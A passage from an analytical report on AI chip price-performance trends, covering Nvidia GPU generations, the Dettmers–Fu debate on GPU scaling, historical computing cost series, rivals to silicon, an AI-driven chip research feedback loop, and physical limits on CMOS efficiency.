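Performance per dollar also grew more slowly after 2020 than the nine-year average suggests. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers about 3.7 times the performance per dollar of the A100, which came out in 2020. That leaves a gain of about tenfold for the four years from the P100 to the A100. On these rough figures, growth was nearly 80% a year in the first period and about 30% a year in the second.

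### Why other series rise more slowly

Earlier studies found slower growth, mostly because they measured something else.

| Series | Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | operations × bits, per dollar | 1.7 years | 49% |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit operations per dollar | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Epoch AI, top GPUs at any time | 32-bit operations per dollar | 2.95 years | 26% |
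| Rahman | 16-bit operations per chip | 2.3 years | 36% |

The two 32-bit rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022). Since 2017, Nvidia has put most of its effort into circuits that multiply tables of numbers shorter than 32 bits, and a 32-bit series misses nearly all of the resulting gains. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit figures and warns that real training may run faster than its chart suggests. The last row comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), which measures speed per chip rather than price. Each generation of chips has cost more than the last.

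Definitions of price also differ. The 49% series uses the price of the chip alone, adjusted for consumer prices. An older Epoch AI series divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and adjusts it with an index of producer prices. Higher prices for the rest of the server therefore slow the improvement shown in the older series but don't affect the newer one.

The biggest weakness of the 49% figure is probably that it covers only three years, with one change of chip generation. A series that stopped in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress. The choice of trend greatly affects forecasts, because over ten years, growth of 26% a year multiplies performance per dollar by ten, while growth of 49% multiplies it by 54.

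### Matrix circuits

Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Nvidia, 2023) compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. It attributes about 16-fold of this roughly 1,000-fold gain to number formats, 12.5-fold to complex instructions and 2.5-fold to manufacturing. Those multiply to 500, and sparsity supplies the remaining factor of two. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so 500-fold is the fairer total.

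The complex instructions reduce the energy a processor spends preparing to calculate. A GPU has to fetch each instruction from memory and decode it before doing any arithmetic. According to Nvidia's slides for the MLSys conference, the arithmetic in one 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, and the overhead takes 20 times as much. A matrix instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. Its arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead adds only 22%. For the same amount of arithmetic, total energy falls by a factor of 17, from 21 times the energy of the arithmetic alone to 1.22 times.

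Nvidia introduced these circuits with the V100 in 2017, and peak speed rose almost sixfold from the P100, to 125 trillion operations a second. This explains much of the rapid growth in performance per dollar before 2020. The gain is hard to repeat because overhead in the 8-bit version adds only 16% to the energy used for arithmetic, so removing it completely would save only about 14% of the total energy.

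### Shorter numbers

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers by combining every digit of one with every digit of the other. Cutting the numbers from 32 bits to 8 therefore shrinks the multiplier to roughly a sixteenth of its size, which matches the 16-fold gain in Dally's breakdown. Memory traffic falls only fourfold because it is proportional to the length of the numbers.

Chips have since moved to 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB300 runs three times as fast as 8-bit. The number of bits can't fall much further, because two bits can represent only four values and training already needs careful scaling to control 4-bit rounding errors. But much of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic has yet to reach training, because developers have mostly trained with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

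### Bigger packages

Designers can also make a processor faster by making it bigger and giving it more power. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, examined 4,031 processors released since 2000 and found that GPUs had become faster mainly because of higher clock rates, and partly because of larger chips and more power. Clock rates had tripled to 1.8 GHz, and the power of top models had levelled off at about 300 watts because cooling could not keep up. Better cooling has since raised that limit. The A100 draws 400 watts and the H100 draws 700, according to slides by Dally.

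The H100 is about as large as a single piece of silicon can be, so Nvidia joined two such pieces in each Blackwell package. Both generations use manufacturing processes from TSMC's 5 nm family. Comparing the H100 with the Blackwell-based GB300 therefore comes close to a natural experiment on how much chip design can lower the price of compute when transistors hardly improve.

Performance per dollar rose 2.33-fold. If the GB300's score is the 4-bit one, Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000, or $21,000 for each of the two pieces of silicon. The gain then splits into three factors:

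- Each piece performs 1,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 1,000 trillion for the H100, a gain of 1.25.
- Each piece costs $21,000, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, a gain of 1.24.
- Extra speed at 4 bits adds a gain of 1.5.

The first and third factors are gains from design, and together they come to about 1.9. The second is Nvidia's pricing. At 16 bits the third factor disappears, and the total gain is only 1.55. Design therefore did lower the price of compute without a new node, but more than half of its contribution helps only developers who can work with 4-bit numbers.

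Dally's breakdown probably understates how much manufacturing contributed to the earlier gains. It attributes only a factor of 2.5 in the 500-fold gain to manufacturing, yet transistor density rose nearly ninefold between the 28 nm and 5 nm nodes, and Nvidia needed the extra transistors to build its matrix circuits. Rahman credits rising transistor counts and specialised design together, which seems more accurate. The record up to 2022 therefore provides little evidence of what design can achieve on its own.

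### Memory and links between chips

Epoch AI's series uses peak arithmetic speed, so it does not capture improvements in memory speed, which limits how much of that peak a developer can use. The A100 read 2 trillion bytes a second, the H100 about 3 trillion, and the GB300 reads 8 trillion. The H100 cost $26,000 and the GB300 costs $42,000, so memory speed per dollar rose about 1.65-fold from one to the other. Training steps limited mainly by memory speed got cheaper by that factor, with no further gain from faster arithmetic.

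Links between chips have a similar effect. Nvidia now connects 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that they can work on one model almost as a single processor. This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, whose tokens constantly move between chips. The series excludes the cost of the rack, and each GB300's share of that cost adds roughly a third to the chip's price.

Peak speed can be a poor guide to the cost of inference, which means running a finished model. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, Nvidia's rack-scale systems led clearly when engineers used the latest techniques. But SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, a comparison from mid-2026, found a different result for long, multi-step tasks on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In that test, the newer GB300 rack cost 54% more than the older B200 for the same work, and the B300 cost 47% more. Ranking the systems by peak performance per dollar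 would have given the opposite order. The systems ran different software, which may account for much of the gap.

### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025 two researchers who specialise in efficient AI computation drew opposite conclusions from this record. Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that all gains since then have come from features that can each be added only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.

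Dettmers bases his argument on the movement of data. Shrinking transistors improves arithmetic much more than it improves moving numbers to the arithmetic circuits, because moving them gets harder with distance and larger memories are farther away. Memory already fills most of a chip's area. Nvidia could easily fit far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, Dettmers writes, but the memory could not supply them with numbers. He doesn't think new number formats will solve the problem either. His own research on running models with short numbers identified the best 4-bit formats, and manufacturers have adopted them. He expects designers to trade memory use against speed without improving both. He allows for better high-bandwidth memory, cheaper packaging and better racks, but thinks the gains from racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

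The GB300 gives about 3.7 times the performance per dollar of the A100, which came out two years after the supposed peak, so the claim about 2018 is wrong if taken literally. Shorter number formats explain only part of the gain. In the 16-bit format, which Nvidia chips have supported since the P100, the gain is still about 2.5-fold, or 20% a year. Two of the listed features, 16-bit arithmetic and matrix circuits, had also arrived before 2018.

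His broader argument holds up better. Growth did slow after the matrix circuits arrived, and little of their overhead is left to remove. The series doesn't show whether designers will find new features to replace the old ones. Joining two pieces of silicon, which was not on his list of past gains, raised the GB300's peak speed more than any change to the circuits did.

Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (programs that carry out individual steps on a GPU) at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs use only about 20% of a chip's peak speed and inference often uses less than 10%, so better software and 4-bit training could deliver the next tenfold gain. Fu adds that the models available at the time had been trained on older hardware, so they were little guide to what the newest chips could do.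 The two continued the argument in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed data movement and Fu the unused capacity.

The 20% figure is realistic, since it is close to the utilisation of the Beam run and of Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 run at 8 bits. But better utilisation is a one-off gain as well. Going from 20% to 100%, which no real training run comes near, would multiply useful performance by five, the same gain the 49% trend produces in about four years.

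Fu's order of magnitude therefore depends heavily on 4-bit training. A run that used 4-bit numbers throughout and reached half of the GB300's peak speed would perform 7,500 trillion operations a second on each chip, about six times as many as Nvidia's engineers got with DeepSeek-V3. That is optimistic, because faster arithmetic leaves the chip waiting for data a larger share of the time, so utilisation tends to fall with faster formats. Some steps also need more precise numbers.

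There is direct evidence of unused capacity in inference. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reported a 100-fold improvement in 26 days on the same model, from software alone. The gain was this large partly because the first software was so poor. On AMD's MI355X, for example, engineers could not use the model's native 4-bit and 8-bit version on release day. A mature training program does not have this kind of unused capacity.

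Larger estimates of how fast prices are falling usually include improvements to AI models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, which they attribute to competition and better algorithms as well as hardware.

### The first chips after the exchange

Dettmers also predicted that GPUs had essentially seen their last significant generation. Nvidia's Rubin, which reached full production in 2026, is the first test. The prediction failed on speed, since Rubin is much faster than the GB300 in every format.

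He has a better case on price. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs about 1.95 times as much as a GB300 rack with the same number of chips.

| Bits per number | Gain in speed, GB300 to Rubin | Change in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6× | −18% |
| 8 | 3.5× | +79% |
| 4 | 2.3× | +20% |

Epoch AI's method would use each chip's best score, which is at 4 bits for the GB300 and at either 8 or 4 bits for Rubin. That gives a gain of 20% for a whole generation, well short of 49% a year. The large gain at 8 bits mostly reflects Nvidia's choice to raise 8-bit performance to the 4-bit level. Developers who still need 16-bit numbers would pay more per operation than before, which looks like the kind of trade-off Dettmers expected.

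These are an analyst's estimates of rack prices during a memory shortage, and Rubin will get cheaper if memory does. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) still gave the trend as 49% in November 2026, but its price data stop at the end of 2025 and include no Rubin chips. The figure will change once buyers have moved to Rubin in large numbers, and the size of the change will depend on what they actually pay. It is also not yet clear whether large training runs can use Rubin's faster 8-bit and 4-bit circuits as fully as they used the GB300's.

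## The case that new kinds of processor will take over

People who think new kinds of processor will take over can accept that silicon will stop improving. They expect a successor because of the history of computing, the money now going into alternatives and the prospect that AI will speed up chip research.

### Five technologies in a row

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the historical argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. These machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar rose through every change, so Moore's law covers only the latest part of a longer trend.

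Kurzweil attributes the trend to feedback. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and cheaper computing attracts more money for research. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the price of computing to keep falling afterwards.

The argument can hold even if no one can yet name the successor. An engineer in 1940 could have correctly judged that relays would never switch much faster, but computers still sped up because vacuum tubes, and later transistors, replaced relays.

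Kurzweil also claimed that the trend was speeding up. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

### Nordhaus's price series

The economist William Nordhaus built a more careful series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), using prices and speeds he collected for 253 devices. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several: addition speed for the oldest devices, formulas that include memory and word length for early computers, and standard test programs for recent ones.

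To check the links, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do plain additions and multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on his linked index. The absolute prices need more caution, because AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* warns that the scale on a chart in a 2001 version of the study looks wrong by about seven orders of magnitude.

Nordhaus found that the price of computation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. (In his conclusion he gives two trillion, which matches his figure for the gain in speed alone.) He reports logarithmic rates, so a rate of 60.8% a year means that performance per dollar grew by 84% a year (e^0.608 = 1.84). The table converts his rates this way.

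| Period | Technology | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | hand, mechanical, relays | about 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | vacuum tubes | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | tubes, then transistors | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | transistors | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | transistors, then microprocessors | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | microprocessors | 110% | 0.9 years |
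| 1995–2006 | microprocessors | 84% | 1.1 years |

The series supports Kurzweil on one important point: the price kept falling for six decades, even as engineers went from tubes to transistors to microprocessors.

It gives much less support to the idea that new technologies caused most of the fall. Between the median machine of the 1970s and that of 2000–2006, the price fell 4.3-million-fold, all in the era of the microprocessor. From hand calculation to the 1970s, it had fallen about 770,000-fold. Progress after the war was slowest in the decade when microprocessors replaced separate transistors, though Nordhaus could not establish why.

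The earlier changes in the kind of switch also came close together. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers start in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942 and transistors in 1956. Integrated circuits and microprocessors pack transistors more tightly but still use them as switches. Computers have therefore used the same kind of switch for 70 years, and people who expect new kinds of processor to take over are predicting that it will change again.

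Kurzweil's claim of steady acceleration does not fit the series either. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would have raised performance per dollar about 10,000-fold. At Nordhaus's rates, it rose about twelvefold, with most of the gain after 1945. Mechanical calculators were not much of an advance. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus added columns of numbers in 75 seconds on average, while an expert with an electric calculator took 120.

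More recent figures support this. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the gain since 2005 at 11,200-fold and the doubling time at about sixteen months. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* calculates from his own data that his forecast for 2023 was about 100 times too high. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

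*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's plot and finds that the old trend still holds. But a graphics card reaches its peak speed only on highly parallel work, so comparing it with older general-purpose computers makes recent progress look faster than it is.

### Rivals that silicon beat

A list of technologies that took over leaves out the ones that didn't, several of which once looked as promising as today's alternatives.

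Electrons move about six times as easily in gallium arsenide as in silicon, so the material could make faster switches. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose it for the Cray-3. He began the machine in 1988 and hoped it would run about 12 times as fast as his previous one. His company delivered one Cray-3 and went bankrupt in 1995 before delivering the next model. Tera Computer's first machine used about 26 gallium arsenide chips for a processor design that the company's next machine fitted onto a single silicon chip. Gallium arsenide has no natural oxide that insulates the gate as well as silicon's does, and it doesn't speed up positive charge carriers as it does electrons, so it is poorly suited to the paired transistors of CMOS.

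Superconducting computers switch with currents that flow without resistance at very low temperatures. IBM worked on them for well over a decade but scaled back the programme in 1983, because silicon had improved so much that their expected advantage over it no longer justified the difficulty. Bubble memory, which stored bits as tiny magnetic regions moving through a thin film, reached the market in the late 1970s. Within a few years, cheaper memory chips and hard disks had limited it to niche uses such as military equipment.

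Three-dimensional molecular computing, which Kurzweil (2007) named as the sixth technology, has also been slow to arrive. He said that a circuit made from nanotubes would reach the market the next year, but nearly two decades later, almost all processors are still silicon CMOS.

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay by a sceptic, treats this record as evidence against new kinds of processor. Many people have tried to beat silicon for an enormous reward, which the essay calls "a trillion dollar bill that nobody has picked up". The author expects conventional manufacturing to win for the foreseeable future and progress to end in perhaps 30 years, but accepts that computing with light might still break through. The argument is a little too broad, since it would have counted equally against the transistor in 1946.

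In each of these failures, silicon kept improving while its rival was in development. Suppose a new processor offers ten times the performance per dollar of today's silicon but takes ten years to reach the market.

| Silicon's growth per year | Source of the rate | Silicon's gain in ten years | Better value after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Nordhaus, 1995–2006 | 440-fold | silicon |
| 49% | Epoch AI, AI chips since 2023 | 54-fold | silicon |
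| 20% | 16-bit arithmetic, A100 to GB300 | 6-fold | new processor |

The break-even rate is 26% a year, which compounds to about a tenfold improvement over ten years. If silicon is now improving more slowly than that, a rival that would have had no chance in 1995 could win. The new-processor view therefore depends on the other two, because it is stronger if manufacturing is near its limits but weaker if better design can make up for them.

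### Money for alternatives

The economic argument is that a cheaper device would be worth more now than ever before. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of servers includes about $30 billion of computing hardware. A processor that did the same work for half the price would save the owner about $15 billion per gigawatt, far more than chips have usually cost to develop. Cray, by comparison, sold to a handful of government laboratories and large companies.

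Some of this money now goes to processors that use new physical principles. Specialists in AI systems, analog circuits, computing theory and neuroscience founded Unconventional AI in 2025. Its investor Sequoia Capital says the company wants to bring "biology-scale efficiency" to AI. In June 2026 it presented a series of models based on oscillators, which are circuits whose signals repeat in a cycle (Deutscher, 2026, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*). By October, it and two other companies had disclosed a combined $2.075 billion in financing (EconoTimes, *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding*).

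But that total overstates how much money is going to new kinds of processor. Nearly half of it, $1 billion, went to Etched, which makes digital silicon chips for running AI models, and another part went to Legora, which sells legal software.

Investors are also paying to improve silicon. Velaura AI raised $110 million in August 2026 for silicon chips that it says cut AI's power use by a factor of two to four. Dina (2026) reported that the company was talking to three of the four largest cloud companies, in *Velaura AI raises $110mn for low-power AI chips*. If Velaura's figure is right, a new kind of processor has to become two to four times as efficient to keep the same lead over silicon.

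A single N2 factory costs the incumbent about $28 billion, more than 13 times what the three companies raised together. The feedback Kurzweil describes, in which success attracts money for further progress, applies to silicon as well as to computing in general.

The best reply is that investors seek the highest returns, and returns in silicon manufacturing are shrinking because factories cost more while transistors no longer get cheaper. At some point, another billion dollars should achieve more if spent on a different technology. This argument is plausible for devices that existing factories can make with small changes. But a device that needs new materials would also need its own production lines, and its makers would have to pay for them before they had many customers.

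### The chip technology feedback loop

The newest argument is that AI itself will do the research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe a "chip technology feedback loop", which works as follows:

1. AI takes over the thinking in chip research, including the work that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes lithography machines.
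2. The research produces chips that perform more operations per dollar.
3. The same spending then buys more compute, which runs more AI researchers and trains more capable ones.
4. Those researchers improve the chips again.

A loop like this does not have to accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Davidson and colleagues measure this with a number, r, which is how many times performance doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In symbols, if R is that total and A is performance per dollar, then A is proportional to Rʳ. Once AI does all the research and spending on chips stays fixed, new research arrives at a rate proportional to A. The growth rate of R is then proportional to

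A ÷ R = Rʳ ÷ R = Rʳ⁻¹

Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, because this rate then rises as research accumulates, and slows if r is less than 1. At r = 4, each doubling of R would take an eighth as long as the one before.

Davidson and colleagues start from past data on chip research, which suggest an r of about 5. They lower this to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, with laboratories, equipment and the like making up the rest. They then roughly double it to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models. They reduce it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first. They reduce it again, by an unstated amount, because experts say current chips are approaching their limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1" and put the chance that this loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 65%, leaving aside regulation and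 other human obstacles. They call the work a rough research note.

The estimate of 5 comes from decades in which chipmakers could keep shrinking silicon transistors, so it measures how well research paid off within one technology. It provides little evidence about how much research it takes to replace that technology. A fast loop might still bring the replacement closer by using up silicon's remaining improvements sooner. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the remaining room for improvement at about two orders of magnitude for the current kind of chip and six in all.

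### What AI has done in chip design

The results by 2026 were useful but modest. Google uses AI to arrange the circuits on its TPUs, and the sceptic's essay cites a 6.2% reduction in wiring length on one chip. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, a change that Google adopted for an upcoming TPU. Vinci, which uses AI to simulate heat and other physical effects in chip designs, raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

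The essay argues that such gains come only once. It also argues that AI will not transform chip design because placing and wiring circuits is NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best layout of a large chip in a practical time. The second argument is weak because human designers face the same difficulty, and AI only has to find better layouts than they do. A few early results also reveal little about what more capable systems will achieve.

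All these examples improve conventional chips, partly because engineers can check simulations of silicon against decades of measurements. For a new device, they have to make the measurements first.

### Experiments take time

Those measurements are the step most likely to slow the loop. A wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced factory, so a team that needs the result of one test before it can plan the next gets about four rounds a year, however fast it thinks. N2 took more than two years to get from promising test chips to production, even though it still uses silicon transistors.

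The 60% assumption in the calculation by Davidson and colleagues hides this problem, because it means extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. A thousandfold increase in thinking, with the same laboratories, counts as much as a 63-fold increase in everything (1,000^0.6 = 63). Suppose instead that thinking takes 60% of a project's time and factory work, which nobody can shorten, takes the other 40%. Even instant thinking would then finish the project only 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4).

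The truth probably lies between the two. AI researchers could choose better experiments, put many variants on one wafer and replace some tests with simulations. They could also design faster test equipment, though it would still have to be built. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study published by Forethought, finds that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting that condition, so slow factories do not rule out acceleration. But as long as new chips take months to make and longer to install, the chip loop can't produce runaway growth.

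AI may help new processors most with software, since writing it doesn't require a factory. Nvidia's rivals have long struggled because developers write programs for Nvidia's chips first, and an unfamiliar type of processor needs almost all software rewritten. AI agents can do much of that rewriting, which removes one of the advantages that protected silicon chips from earlier rivals.

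## How much room physics leaves

How much more research can improve chips, whether people or AI do it, depends on how close today's chips are to the limits of physics. Researchers at Epoch AI have published two models of those limits for conventional chips, one for the speed of a GPU and one for the energy it uses per operation.

### A ceiling on the speed of a GPU

The speed model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), uses data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI looked for the features that best explain a GPU's peak speed on 32-bit numbers and settled on two. One is the number of cores, the small units that do the arithmetic. The other is the process size, which is the number of nanometres in the name of the manufacturing node. The fitted equation accounts for 95% of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale:

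log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Over those years, the number of cores grew by about 29% a year and the process size fell by about 14% a year. At those rates, the equation gives a 34% annual gain in speed, four-fifths of it from the added cores. Smaller transistors help mostly by making room for more cores.

Epoch AI then extended both trends until each reached a limit. The size at which transistors stop shrinking is drawn at random from a range that is mostly below 3 nm. The bottom of the range is about 0.7 nm, not much wider than a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by giving each one fewer transistors, until the cores are too simple to perform well. The simplest cores in the data have 600,000 transistors. In 1,000 runs of the model, growth slows when transistors stop shrinking, at a median date of 2030, and ends when cores can't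 be made any simpler, at a median date of 2033. The final speed is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Nvidia's Rubin reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, which is within that range, but it joins two large pieces of silicon. The model assumes that GPUs stay about the same size, so its ceiling applies to each piece separately. Each piece reaches 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the predicted ceiling is still 1.5 to 15 times higher.

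That measure has little to do with training AI models, because it leaves out the matrix circuits that do nearly all of the computation. The table uses Nvidia's listed speeds for Rubin.

| Arithmetic on Rubin | FLOP/s | Share of the highest forecast ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.13 |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 17.5 |
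| 4-bit, matrix circuits | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 35 |

Nvidia has also used transistors differently than the model assumes. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 896 matrix circuits and 224 blocks of ordinary cores. If each block has 128 cores, as in the previous two generations, Rubin has about 12 million transistors per core. Among the GPUs in the original data, those used for large AI experiments had between 2.6 and 12 million. Nvidia has put many of its extra transistors into other parts of the chip instead of making the cores simpler.

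The dates are less reliable than the ceiling because they depend on the names of process nodes. Epoch AI found that these names had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor in the past. But gates at the 3 nm node are still about 48 nm apart, and TSMC plans to reach its "1.4 nm" node in 2028 with a density gain of only 20%. Transistor density would have been a safer basis for the dates, since node names can approach the width of an atom long before transistors do.

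The ceiling depends partly on which GPUs Epoch AI uses to fit the trend. The figures above are for the fastest GPUs at any time. The median GPU reaches the two limits in 2034 and 2039, and its final speed is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although the physical limits are the same. Epoch AI trusts the figures for the fastest GPUs more. The model leaves out chips with several layers of transistors, which could raise the ceiling, and accounts for heat only indirectly.

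Epoch AI puts the limit at 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. Three years is about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so a GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²² to 10²³ operations in that time. The figure is therefore the lifetime output of one GPU, which Epoch AI seems to have forgotten to divide by the GPU's price. At $30,000 per GPU, the correct range is about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. A GB300 already delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at 16 bits, after allowing for utilisation, electricity and its share of the rack, so the corrected range isn't a ceiling for AI chips either.

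### Energy lost in switches and wires

The energy model avoids node names and starts from what each operation has to do. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, add up the energy a chip loses in switching transistors and in charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

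They assume that at least one wire has to charge for each transistor that switches. For the other inputs, they use ranges of values that an ideal conventional chip computing with 4-bit numbers might reach.

| Input | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | the physical minimum for a bit, plus a margin against errors |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier has about 300, of which a tenth switch at a time |
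| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | the top of the range is today's value, unchanged since 2007 |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm today |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 volts today |

When every input is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors lose about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Older estimates that counted only the transistors therefore missed about half of the loss. Leakage is small with FinFETs, which replaced an older type of transistor in the 2010s. A chip with 80 billion FinFETs would leak about a hundredth of a watt, compared with about 520 watts for the same number of the older type.

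Ho and colleagues then drew the inputs at random many times, treating every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as many gates, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

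The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Ho and colleagues summarise the range as 50- to 1,000-fold, with an even chance that progress stops before it reaches about 200-fold.

Chips released since then have used little of this room. The comparison below uses Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips.

| Bits per number | Estimated limit, FLOP per joule | Rubin site, FLOP per joule | Room left |
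|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180-fold |
| 8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹² | 170-fold |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 340-fold |

The site figures include cooling and networking, so the chips alone are somewhat closer to the limit. A 200-fold gain would take about 20 years at the 30% a year that Veedrac estimated for recent AI chips, or 38 years at TSMC's 15% a year.

Most of the remaining room depends on changes that the chip industry does not expect soon. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, the industry's 2022 roadmap (the IRDS) projects that the distance between gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, that the voltage will fall to 0.6 volts and that the capacitance of wires will not fall at all. With those forecasts and 300 wires per operation, the model's limit drops to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, only 17 times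 better than a Rubin site. The other factor of 20 has to come from much shorter wires, much lower voltages and better insulation, the improvements that supporters of the manufacturing-limit view doubt.

The lowest practical voltage is especially uncertain. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but studies of real circuits find that leakage wastes too much energy below about 0.2 volts, and one study puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. The energy lost in wires grows with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.5 to 0.2 volts would cut that loss about sixfold.

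The model also understates the energy that memory uses, because it mainly includes the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Reading a bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes 80. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules today and would take 0.0034 at the estimated limit. One read would then use as much energy as more than 20,000 operations, compared with about 500 now. Unless memory improves too, any step that does not reuse its numbers thousands of times would lose most of the gain in arithmetic.

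### The Landauer limit

The 200-fold estimate applies only to conventional chips, but any machine that erases information is subject to the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that erasing a bit must release.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one, and the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to kT ln 2. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

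1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Physicists confirmed the principle in 2012 in an experiment with a one-bit memory, according to *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013).

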